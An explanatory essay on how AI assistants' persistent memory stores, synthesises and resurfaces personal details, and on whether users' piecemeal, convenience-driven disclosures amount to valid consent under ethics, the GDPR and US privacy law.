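# Convenience-driven consent and persistent memory in AI assistants

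## How an AI assistant remembers a user

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude now have persistent memory, which means they keep information about their users after a conversation ends and draw on it in later ones. This saves people from repeating themselves. Someone who mentioned in March that she is a vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes in June. Over months or years, the assistant also builds up a profile of her work, tastes, family and sometimes health, and this can happen without her ever deciding to have one. Convenience-driven consent is this kind of acceptance, in which a person goes along with data collection through many small, useful acts and makes no single decision about the whole. Whether it amounts to real consent is a legal and ethical question, but the answer depends partly on what information the assistant keeps, who selects it, and where it comes up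 again.

### Three things people call memory

People use "memory" for several parts of an AI system that work quite differently. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) distinguish between what a model learned in training, what it can read during the current conversation, and what the application stores for later.

Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. Its knowledge of subjects such as pharmacology or *Moby-Dick* is stored in these parameters, and engineers call this parametric memory. Chatting with the model almost never changes the parameters. A user's words can still influence a future model, since OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the company may train on personal users' chats and remembered information when a model-improvement setting is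 on. But the assistant's recall of a user does not depend on this training.

The context is all the text the model reads to write its next reply: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and any notes the software has added. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for lay readers, puts the maximum size for the company's flagship models at a million tokens (word fragments), or about three copies of Moby-Dick. Even within one conversation, the model carries nothing over from message to message by itself, so the application sends it the history again each time, whole or in summary.

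Software saves persistent memory as text in the application's storage during or after a chat, and later copies some of it into the context of another chat. As Loomba and Leong point out, this storage can look much like a conventional database of personal information, which a company can search, correct and delete from in ways it cannot with trained parameters. So when a user has trouble seeing or removing what an assistant holds about her, the cause is usually a design choice rather than the opacity of the model.

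### One fact, from chat to answer

In an invented example, a user asks her assistant why she has been sleeping badly and mentions, "I have started taking an antidepressant." Companies publish only part of how their assistants' memory works, so some of the detail below comes from systems that researchers have described openly.

In ChatGPT's original design, the model selected what to remember by calling a tool named "bio", much as it could call tools to make images or search files. Whatever text it sent to "bio" became a saved memory, a short separate note about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced these calls in chat records donated by 80 ChatGPT users. In conversations that produced at least one memory, about one in eleven user messages triggered a note.

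Assistants should be less likely to store health details than other information. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory feature in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), it committed to steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked. But Dash and colleagues found health information among the stored memories, so OpenAI's filter did not keep out all such details, at least during the period they studied. Claude does not store health details by default.

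Next the system writes the note and fits it in with the others. *D-Mem*, a research system from March 2026, does this with a modified version of Mem0, an open memory program. A language model reads the recent messages and the ten existing notes closest to them in meaning, then adds a note, updates one, deletes one or does nothing. If one of the existing notes were "User takes no medication", updating it would be the sensible choice. Otherwise the model would add a note such as "User has started taking an antidepressant."

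That line is in the third person and omits the sleep problem. Rewording can also add information. When one user in the study by Dash and colleagues typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." This is an inference, because the user never said so. It is fairly harmless, but the same kind of inference could turn the antidepressant into "User has depression", although doctors also prescribe these drugs for anxiety and chronic pain. Loomba and Leong describe a related error, in which a user with a gluten allergy asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend and the system infers that the allergy has gone.

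Six weeks later the user asks for a wine to serve to colleagues at dinner. In many systems the software turns her question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the stored notes with the nearest embeddings. *D-Mem* fetches the nearest 30 and then has a language model filter out the irrelevant ones. A sample instruction in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has room for 20. When the number of notes is fixed, a note can be included without being close to the question, as long as it is closer than the notes left out. For a user with 40 notes, a list of 20 is half of what the system holds on her. Wine and medication are also fairly close in meaning, which makes a note about medication more likely to be included.

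The software then places the notes in the context ahead of her question, where she does not see them, along with an instruction for using them. One version in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tells the model to "Use the memories below to personalise your answer where relevant" and not to force in unrelated ones. Another tells it to make personalisation the primary goal and to tailor its answers even to general factual questions. So the same note and question can produce different answers depending on an instruction that a developer wrote and the user has never read.

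In this case the answer recommends two wines and adds that, since she has started an antidepressant, she may want to ask her doctor about alcohol. That is good advice if she is alone, but the assistant did not check who was reading in any of the steps above. If a colleague is looking at the screen while they plan the dinner, the answer discloses her prescription.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each without memory and with four add-on memory systems, on 1,700 questions designed to catch irrelevant, repetitive or flattering use of personal details. Adding memory lowered scores by 26 to 61 percent. The memory systems returned many notes even when the question was on an unrelated topic, and the models gave each token of those notes more than twice the attention they gave a token of the question. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the experiment did not cover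 the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude, so the percentages cannot be assumed to hold for current products. The failure has not gone away, though, and *PersonaMem-v3*, a benchmark from August 2026, still tests for it with examples such as a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in facial surgery.

### Four ways of storing

The system saved the antidepressant note without being asked. If the user had requested it ("remember that I take an antidepressant"), the stored note would look the same, but she would know that it existed and roughly how it was worded. Without a request, she has to notice an on-screen message or check the settings to find out. OpenAI offered both ways of saving memories from the start. Its announcement gives the example of a parent who mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish and later gets a suggestion for a birthday card showing a jellyfish in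 a party hat. Most of the saved memories that Dash and colleagues examined were created without a request.

An assistant can also search past chats when a new question seems to call for it, without writing any notes. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these searches appear as a visible step in the conversation, with links to the chats that Claude drew on. Such a search would find the user's sentence in its original wording, next to the question about sleep, but could not find a chat that she had deleted.

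In background synthesis, a process reads many past conversations and rewrites the assistant's picture of the user without being asked, usually while nobody is chatting. *MindMemOS* (2026) documents one such process in an open system. The process takes recently added notes, gathers older notes about the same person or thing, and has a language model look for duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. A second call to the model plans the repairs, which may merge, update, archive or link notes.

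Besides tidying, synthesis can find patterns that no single session would reveal, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In the invented case, the user might mention the antidepressant, describe the bad sleep and ask about unpaid leave in three separate chats. A synthesis could combine these into a sentence saying that the user is going through a difficult time, even though the user never wrote that.

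Anthropic and OpenAI have recently moved in opposite directions. Claude's older memory summarised a user's chats every 24 hours, but Anthropic has replaced it for most users with separate topics that Claude saves during the chat. OpenAI started with separate notes and later switched to synthesis.

### OpenAI's move from saved memories to dreaming

OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The saved memories also became outdated because nothing revised them.

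In April 2025 OpenAI added a first version of what it calls dreaming, a background process that synthesizes a user's chat history. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025) that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations and put it into the context at the start of every new chat. He got the model to print his summary, which covered his programming interests, his cooking, his fondness for pelicans, his home town of Half Moon Bay and the average length of his messages. When he asked for a picture of his dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT included a "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background.

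A standing summary of this kind skips the similarity search. If the antidepressant had been in the summary, the model would have received that information with the wine question, and with the picture of the dog too. Willison granted that the summary's contents were fairly well chosen. He complained about the lack of control, because he could browse the old notes and delete the ones he didn't want, but could not do the same with the summary.

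The June 2026 version rebuilt dreaming so that it no longer merely supplements the saved list. It can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and, depending on plan and region, connected apps (outside accounts, such as Gmail, that the user lets the assistant read). The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the resulting memory as a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can read and correct an overview of this profile, called the memory summary, though OpenAI states on its help page that the summary may leave things out. OpenAI also states there that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, but looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve the answer.

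Dreaming also rewrites plans once their date has passed. OpenAI gives the example of a memory that reads "You're going to Singapore in July" and becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user who is back home in California asks for take-out that is still open. The old system lists all-night places in Singapore, but with the revised memory she gets restaurants near her home.

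A memory about a trip is easy to update because the trip has an end date. A prescription often has none, or none that the user mentions in a chat, so the process must either leave "has started taking an antidepressant" unchanged as it gets older or guess whether it is still true. Repeated rewriting also causes what Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, calls summarisation drift. Each pass drops details that came up only rarely, until only a generic version of the history remains. A remark such as "My doctor wants to try it for eight weeks" is likely to be lost this way.

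### What the user gains

The new system scores much higher on OpenAI's own tests, according to figures reported by The Decoder. Success at recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5 percent with the 2024 system to 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent, and the score for staying current from 52.2 to 75.1 percent within a year. As OpenAI describes them, the tests reward the model for using what it remembers. The model seems to get credit for leaving a memory out only when the user has asked it to, as in the company's example "don't bring up Stan again."

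OpenAI's announcement compares ChatGPT's answers with and without memory. In one example, an underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the camera can control the flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and warns that the camera, housing and flash must all be compatible, leaving the photographer to work out which products are. With memory, it already has the camera model, the housing and both flash units from earlier chats. It recommends the one trigger that fits the first flash and a different converter for the second, and adds that probably no single device will work with both.

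Sensitive information can be just as useful. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a traveller, Wadsworth Kaplan, who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT suggested a fifth based on lab results Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. Without health data in its memory, ChatGPT would have missed it. Such benefits are part of why people accept memory, and any account of consent must acknowledge them.

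### How a memory differs from a chat log

A memory differs from the chat histories that services kept long before they had memory. A chat history is a transcript of the user's own words, in order, along with any doubts or jokes around them, and it mostly goes unread until someone opens it. A memory is a sentence or two in the system's words. The software can bring a memory about a user's sleep into a conversation about wine, travel or a cover letter, when she is not thinking about what she once said.

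The note can also remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, as OpenAI and Anthropic both warn. If she has second thoughts that same evening, she has to find the note and delete it separately. In ChatGPT, she must also clear the fact from any other place where it appears, such as a file or a connected app. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days. She could have avoided creating the note by using a temporary chat, which adds nothing to memory.

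Deleting only the note does not fully remove the information either, because the sentence is still in the chat. Switching memory off does not delete past chats, and if she later switches it back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from them.

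## What makes consent valid

In the wine example, the assistant reused something its user had told it when she asked about her sleep. Whether this wronged her depends largely on what she had agreed to. The moral philosophy paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes consent as a power of competent adults to permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. A patient's agreement, for example, makes a surgeon's incision treatment rather than battery.

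People consent to an act under a particular description, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer exam has not agreed to be touched for other reasons. Similarly, a user who agrees that an assistant may "remember my preferences" has not agreed to let it build a record of her health, even if one process does both.

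Some acts need little or no consent. A waiter who remembers a regular's order wrongs nobody. In medicine, nurses take blood from a patient who silently holds out her arm, while surgeons need a signed form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the requirements for consent get stricter when the risk is higher, the matter is more private, or the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. By that standard, an assistant needs little consent to note that a user is a vegetarian but much more to note that she takes an antidepressant, especially as the company that stores the note may also profit from using it.

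### The usual conditions

Medical ethics has worked out the conditions for valid consent in the most detail. The person must first be competent, meaning able to understand and make the decision. Most adult users are, though some consult an assistant when ill or distressed. The required level of competence can also rise with the stakes of the decision.

The person consenting must also be informed, and ethicists disagree about whether a doctor need only disclose the facts or the patient must also understand them. Disclosure often doesn't produce understanding. Many people who join clinical trials go on believing that the trial exists to treat them, even after researchers have plainly explained that its purpose is to gain knowledge. Adding detail doesn't reliably help, because a form that lists every serious risk can become too long to understand. One common legal test asks what a reasonable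 patient would consider relevant. A reasonable user of an assistant would probably want to know that the system draws conclusions she never stated, and that a note can outlast the chat it came from.

Voluntariness is where convenience might seem to cause trouble, but I think it causes less than one would expect.

Philosophers define coercion, roughly, as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees, whereas a useful feature is an offer. Ethics committees also worry about "undue inducement", an offer so attractive that it clouds judgment, but philosophers who have studied the idea find that this happens less often than the committees fear. The usefulness of memory is a good reason to consent to it. The situation would be different if a company withheld ordinary answers from users who refused memory.

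Consent should also be specific. Bioethicists usually disapprove of a patient giving her doctor blanket permission, but since 2018 US federal rules have let people who give blood in one study authorise its use in later studies that nobody has yet designed. An assistant's memory is more like the blood sample than an operation, because much of its value lies in uses that neither the user nor the company can list in advance.

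Finally, the person must be able to withdraw. A participant may leave a trial at any point, even after signing a consent form. A ChatGPT user can also withdraw, though removing a fact takes several separate deletions.

Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes two senses of informed consent. In the first, autonomous authorisation, a person intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and free of others' control. The second, effective consent, satisfies the rules of a legal system or an institution. Either can occur without the other. A user who clicks "Accept" without reading the terms may give effective consent without autonomously authorising anything, and a mature teenager may give an autonomous authorisation that does not satisfy the rules.

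Their account of understanding also has two parts. The person must understand what she is authorising, and that she is authorising something at all. The second requirement is harder to meet with persistent memory. Someone who mentions a medicine while asking why she sleeps badly thinks of herself as asking a question. She may know that the assistant has a memory and still not regard what she said as permission to store anything.

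### Consent in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, turns most of these conditions into rules. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32, part of the law's explanatory preamble, rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the same standard when it rejected a pre-ticked box for cookies in *Planet49* (2019).

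Article 7 adds that a company must be able to prove consent, keep the request distinct from other matters, and make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Courts and regulators judging whether someone consented freely must pay close attention to whether the company made its service conditional on data it did not need. The European Commission explains that a person must be able to refuse without disadvantage. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta 200 million euros under a related law, the Digital Markets Act, for making users of Facebook and Instagram choose between personalised advertising and a paid subscription.

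Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the most obvious exception is explicit consent, which requires an express statement of agreement. The memory "User has started taking an antidepressant" is health data, and "User has depression" very likely is too, even if it is false. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that information counts as sensitive if someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation from it, and in a 2023 case about Meta that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

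### The grounds that companies state for memory

A company can process ordinary personal data in Europe without consent if it has another legal ground. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds, including consent. The other two that matter most here are contract (the processing is necessary to provide what the user signed up for) and legitimate interests (the company or someone else has a good reason that the user's interests do not override). *Conditions for Valid Consent*, from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, stresses that the law does not rank the grounds and that consent is not the default.

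Google comes closest to asking for consent to memory. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists Memory among the features of the Gemini assistant for which Google relies on consent. ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a record of changes to the document, dates the explicit mention of Memory to April 2026. But Google relies on legitimate interests to customise its services, for example by using a person's location and past conversations to give a more relevant answer. A user could easily take that for memory too, and the notice doesn't clearly separate the two.

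The table of legal grounds in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) does not name memory, and its nearest entry is personalisation. OpenAI relies on contract for some personalisation, such as following a user's custom instructions, and on legitimate interests for other kinds, such as suggesting topics the user may like. A saved memory that the user requested resembles the first example, while a profile written by dreaming seems closer to the second. OpenAI does rely on consent to personalise advertisements for users of its Free and Go plans, which can involve using their past chats. It may therefore need a user's consent to personalise an advertisement from a conversation, but not to personalise an answer from the same conversation.

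Anthropic's July 2026 policy does not name memory in its table either, according to the text compared by ConductAtlas. The company relies on contract for its core service and on either consent or legitimate interests for optional features. Precise location and health-app connections are examples of features that rely on consent. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025) listed only legitimate interests for optional features, so the company has since added consent for some of the more sensitive ones.

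What the user can do depends on the company's legal ground for memory. If the ground is consent, the company must get her agreement first and stop when she withdraws it. If it is legitimate interests, the company can start without asking, provided that it tells her, needs the data for its purpose and has weighed her interests against its own. She can then object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the ground is contract, she has no such right to object, though she can still ask for a copy of her data or end the contract. An opt-out default can therefore be lawful under legitimate interests, but it can never produce valid consent.

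Both alternatives to consent are limited. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice held that contract covers only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service, and doubted that personalised content on Facebook qualified. It also held that Meta's interest in personalised advertising could not override users' interests without their consent. The first holding makes it harder to justify all of an assistant's memory under contract, since ChatGPT worked for more than a year without memory and still works with it switched off. A company could answer that many people now sign up for an assistant because it remembers them. That argument seems right for memories users request.

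Legitimate interests has firmer support as a legal ground. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that developing a conversational agent to assist users could be a legitimate interest. The company must still pass the other parts of the test, including a balancing exercise that considers users' reasonable expectations. In 2025 Italy's authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, 5 million euros, partly for failing to identify a legal ground for its processing.

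Article 9 does not include contract or legitimate interests among its exceptions, so a company that relies on either for ordinary memories still needs explicit consent, or some other exception, to store health data such as the antidepressant note. The company could argue that she volunteered the information, but she did so to get an answer about her sleep and never expressly agreed to its storage for later conversations.

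### The proposed changes to the GDPR

These rules may change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to cut companies' costs by amending the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws. One provision would state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, subject to the usual balancing and an unconditional right to object. This could cover memory, since it is part of operating an assistant.

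The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and make AI training easier (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl writes that the Council would simplify most uses of data, often at the expense of data protection (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The privacy group noyb, citing a leaked draft, had accused the Irish presidency of the Council of putting AI companies' profits above Europeans' fundamental rights (*KI*).

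Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The Council's agreement allows negotiations with Parliament to begin but does not change the law. Even the Commission's proposal would leave the definition of consent in place. It would mainly strengthen the argument that consent is not needed.

### Notice and opt-out in the United States

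American law usually lets a company collect and use personal data if it gives truthful notice, and leaves it to the user to object. The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive or unfair practices, so a company that broke a promise about its assistant's memory would risk a case. But a company that described the memory accurately in its privacy policy would often have met its main duty.

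California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights to see, correct and delete their data, to opt out of its sale, and to limit some uses of sensitive information. As Loomba and Leong point out, the act also treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so "User likes Nirvana" is covered even if the user never said it. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that the right to see one's data includes inferences a company generates internally. The right to delete is worded more narrowly and applies to information collected from the consumer, so it is less clear that she can make a company delete its own inferences.

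Some states do require consent for sensitive data. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, and requires consent for any collection that isn't necessary to provide a product or service the consumer has requested. A dispute about the antidepressant note would probably depend on whether she had requested an assistant that remembers or only an answer about sleep. The European dispute over contract raises a similar question under a different legal rule.

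### Criticisms of notice-and-choice

Many privacy scholars doubt that asking people for permission can protect them, even if companies ask properly. Daniel Solove's "Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma" (2013) gives two reasons. The first is that people don't read privacy notices, don't understand them when they do, and misjudge the risks. The second is that even a careful, well-informed person would face too many companies to manage and could not predict what each small disclosure would reveal when combined with others.

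Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog are more optimistic about consent in the right conditions. In "The Pathologies of Digital Consent" (2019), they argue that it works best when requests are rare, the possible harms are easy to picture, and people have reason to take each decision seriously. Agreeing to surgery fits this description, but agreeing to an AI assistant's memory fits it badly. A user might say hundreds of storable things in a month, each seems trivial, and any harm may appear half a year later as an awkward sentence on a screen.

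Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argue in "Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent" (2014) that refusing to disclose something protects a person less when others disclose it. If enough people do, a company can learn which other traits go with it and infer the same thing about people who kept quiet. A user who never mentions her health may still ask a pattern of questions similar to that of users who did. Nissenbaum has also described a transparency paradox, in which a notice that includes the details that matter is too long to read, and one short enough to read leaves them out.

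Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. A description of a flow specifies who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Consent is only one possible set of terms. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's prescription because treatment requires it, but may not tell the patient's employer, and neither rule depends on the patient having signed a form.

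In the wine example, warning the user privately about alcohol arguably serves much the same purpose as her original question about sleep. Displaying the warning to a colleague changes the recipient and breaks a norm that almost everyone would recognise. The theory explains this difference better than a single "memory on" setting can. The theory's weakness is that assistants have few settled norms of their own. People use the same assistant as a doctor, a secretary and a search engine, and someone has to decide which role's norms apply.

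The main reply to these critics is that replacing people's choices with rules is paternalistic. Solove takes this objection seriously. The "dilemma" in his title is that consent often fails to protect people, but taking the decision away from them denies them the freedom that consent was meant to respect. A ban on remembering health data would have deprived the traveller whose stored lab results led ChatGPT to suggest a fifth vaccination of a real benefit. In "Murky Consent" (2024), Solove therefore proposes that the law treat most privacy consent as partial, giving companies limited permission and leaving them with duties towards the user.

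The charge of paternalism is strongest against a rule that stops an assistant from storing what a user has asked it to store. It is much weaker against a rule that stops the assistant from saving notes on its own judgment, because that rule overrides no decision of the user's. The harder cases fall between these two, where a user deliberately turned memory on and then forgot about it. She chose to use the feature, but she never saw the notes it later produced.

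### Three cases

Suppose first that the user types, "Remember that I take an antidepressant." She knows she is authorising something and can say what it is. If she is a competent adult and nobody has pressured her, her consent is about as good as consent to a memory can be, and it comes close to the express statement that Article 9 requires. It covers that sentence and its ordinary use to help her, but not the inference that she has depression or the use of the note in advertising. Withdrawing her permission would take more effort than giving it did.

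Now suppose a notice told her that the assistant would remember useful details unless she switched memory off, and she closed the notice without reading it. Under the GDPR she has not consented, although the company may be able to rely on legitimate interests for ordinary details. In much of the United States the notice could be enough.

Ethically, the answer depends on whether consent requires actual understanding. She did not consent in Faden and Beauchamp's first sense, because she authorised nothing. Some philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would reply that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, and that the company is not to blame if she neglected it. That reply has some merit if the notice was short, clear and explicit about inferences, and if refusing was easy. The company also cannot simply call her silence tacit consent. A patient who holds out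 her arm to a nurse consents tacitly because both of them know the convention, but people close notices mostly to get them out of the way. One could still presume that she would have agreed if asked, which is plausible for her vegetarianism but much less so for her prescription.

In the last case she writes, "My friend Daniel has been drinking heavily since his divorce. How do I bring it up with him?" The assistant stores a note about Daniel. She cannot consent for him, because one adult cannot ordinarily waive another's rights, and he may never learn that the note exists. The GDPR exempts her own purely personal activity, but not the company's processing. In its notice for Gemini, Google relies on legitimate interests to process data about other people when answering a user's request, such as a request to summarise an email from a named contact. That reasoning fits answering her question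 well, but keeping the note for months is harder to justify. Because the note concerns Daniel's health, Article 9 also applies to it.

According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts*, Anthropic makes users responsible for having the necessary rights or permission to provide what they enter. Few people would ask a friend's permission before seeking advice on how to help him, and it would be odd to expect them to. Contextual integrity is a more workable standard. Daniel could reasonably expect a friend to seek advice about him, but not expect the assistant to mention his drinking when she later plans a dinner with mutual friends. A blanket rule against remembering other people would be too strict, since it would also exclude harmless details such as a toddler's love of jellyfish.

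## How convenience takes the place of a decision

Most of what an assistant learns about a user comes from ordinary requests for help rather than deliberate instructions such as "Remember that I take an antidepressant." The woman in the wine example asks about her sleep in January. In February she asks for help wording a request for unpaid leave, and in April she compares flats that allow dogs. Each time she gives the assistant the details it needs and gets useful help. By summer the assistant has a profile covering her health, job and housing, and she could not name a moment when she agreed to it.

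Convenience-driven consent builds up through small acts. These are real choices, and usually sensible ones, but none of them is a choice about the profile as a whole.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists and lawyers have described the pattern of convenience-driven consent before, though the term is not established in law or philosophy. The economist Alfred Kahn called it "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes. Kahn wrote that when a market adds up a hundred consumers' small choices into a large outcome, those consumers would not necessarily have voted for it. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which closed because travellers mostly drove or flew and took the train only in bad weather. With an AI assistant, one person makes all the small choices, and the software adds them up instead of a market.

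Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, writes in *The Tyranny of Convenience*, a 2018 essay for the *New York Times*, that convenience "seems to make our decisions for us", overriding what people like to think they prefer. He prefers to brew his own coffee, but instant is so easy that he hardly ever does. He doesn't think convenience is bad, because it makes life less arduous, especially for people with the most drudgery. But the coffee drinker can at least see both options, while a user who asks an AI assistant about her sleep is thinking about the answer and does not weigh it against the profile the assistant may keep.

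The most closely related concept is the "privacy nick", which is the name Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) give in *Privacy Nicks* to technology that exposes people a little more but carries little risk of immediate harm, such as a doorbell camera or a phone that unlocks by scanning a face. They argue that American law permits nicks because judges and legislators look for serious harm, readily treat a person's agreement as a waiver, and examine each act by itself instead of the series. For the same reasons, the law would permit an assistant to store a note that someone likes Nirvana, and to store each of the next hundred notes.

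Critics of AI assistants use similar language. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* describes the user's consent, involvement and knowledge as the "friction" that developers will be tempted to remove as assistants automate more. TechCabal's *Are AI assistants active on your smartphone without real consent?* argues that convenience hides how rarely apps explicitly ask people for consent. Both articles hold companies mainly responsible. But convenience can take the place of a decision even when a company behaves well, because the user is focused on her task.

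### Neighbouring kinds of acceptance

With an explicit opt-in, a user reads that the assistant will build a picture of her from past chats and makes a single decision to turn the whole feature on. Convenience-driven consent can still take the place of that decision later. Suppose someone read about ChatGPT's saved memories in 2024 and chose to use them. She agreed to short notes that she could list and delete. If she then carried on as before while OpenAI introduced dreaming, her original choice did not cover the synthesised profile, and she made no new one.

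Accepting a default means leaving a setting alone. A default explains why memory is on, but not why it contains anything. Someone who leaves memory on but uses the assistant only to convert ounces to grams has almost no profile. In convenience-driven consent, the user actively supplies the information that the assistant stores.

Manipulative interface design works against the user's own judgement. A designer might put a bright "Continue" button beside a faint "Not now", or repeat a request every day until the user gives in. Hartzog and colleagues point out that frequent requests wear people down and that companies can design interfaces to exploit their exhaustion. People can also agree for convenience without any such manipulation. Even if both buttons were equally prominent, a person who couldn't sleep would still be thinking about sleep rather than the request. Companion chatbots are a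 harder case because the user may value the company she gets while the designer uses her attachment for something else. In the Columbia Magazine interview *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'*, Wu calls it manipulative to design an AI to become someone's friend or lover in order to extract money or data.

Someone accepts under pressure when refusing would harm her more than she can reasonably bear, for instance if she would lose her job for turning off an assistant's memory. *The Scope of Consent*, a reference article on the ethics of permission, compares coerced consent to a forged theatre ticket, which names a particular show but doesn't entitle anyone to see it. A user who declines memory, however, usually loses only that feature. Wu uses the term "convenience cocoons" for services such as Amazon that try to meet every need so that customers never leave. He similarly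 describes this model as not "fully coercive", and the word "fully" is fair because leaving can become difficult enough to feel like pressure.

### The argument against calling it consent

The case against treating convenience-driven consent as real consent has four premises:

1. The user tells the assistant each fact to get help with the task at hand.
2. Her choice permits the use of the fact for that task, but not its retention or its combination with other facts.
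3. The risk lies mainly in the combination.
4. She does nothing later that accepts the combined profile.

She has therefore not consented to the profile. This follows even without the premise about risk, which explains why the missing consent matters. The requirements for consent get stricter as the stakes rise, and nobody needs to deliberate over a profile that could do no harm.

### Telling an assistant things for later

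One objection to the first premise is that people now expect assistants to remember. OpenAI promotes memory as a way to start conversations from shared context instead of from scratch. A photographer who knows this may mention his camera model partly so that he won't have to mention it again, much as a new patient tells a dentist that she is afraid of needles. If so, he is disclosing it for later tasks as well as the present one, and the premise is false in his case.

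The objection holds for such disclosures, which probably become more common as people get used to assistants with memory. It goes too far if it is taken to mean that expecting something always amounts to permitting it. For example, a tourist may expect pickpockets at a railway station without giving them permission to steal.

People also come to expect what companies already do. Hartzog and colleagues recall that Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, met a public backlash after it was introduced in 2013. When other companies released smart glasses years later, people were more excited than alarmed, although no law had addressed the original complaint. If expecting a practice were enough to permit it, a company could get permission by continuing the practice until people stopped noticing. Hartzog and colleagues quote the philosopher Anneli Jefferson on the general danger that people will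 tolerate a series of small restrictions when they would have refused them all at once.

They admit that slippery-slope arguments have a bad reputation and that such an argument needs a mechanism. One mechanism, which they borrow from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, is falling cost. A town that has already paid for street cameras can add face recognition cheaply, so opponents find it hard to object to the added expense. Assistants are similar, because the chats were already stored before any process synthesised them. OpenAI reports that it cut the computing needed to provide dreaming to free users roughly fivefold, which let it begin extending the feature to them. Someone who started using the free version before it had any memory could therefore acquire a synthesised profile without changing how she uses it.

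### What one choice covers

The second premise relies on the point that people consent to an act only under a particular description. Permission can also run out. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, someone agrees to a kiss and the other person leaves for twenty years. The permission has presumably lapsed, but it is harder to say whether it would lapse if the other person left for a forty-minute bike ride. Similarly, the user clearly permits the assistant to use the information about the antidepressant in its next reply about sleep, but it is much less clear whether she permits the assistant to use it next year.

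But the same article also gives some support to the other side. All consent is broad, because nobody knows every fact about the act she permits. A patient who lets a clinician take her blood has consented even if she doesn't know that the syringe came from Scotland. A company could say that storage is likewise just a detail of how the assistant works. This seems wrong, because storage affects when the fact can come up again and who might see it, which is exactly what a person guarding her privacy cares about.

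Regret is a poor test of what someone permitted. *The Scope of Consent* gives the hypothetical case of a woman who agrees to casual sex with a man who then pesters her for weeks. Her consent was valid, even though she would have refused had she known he would do this. Similarly, a user who understood memory well when she turned it on cannot show that she never consented just by pointing to an embarrassing dinner.

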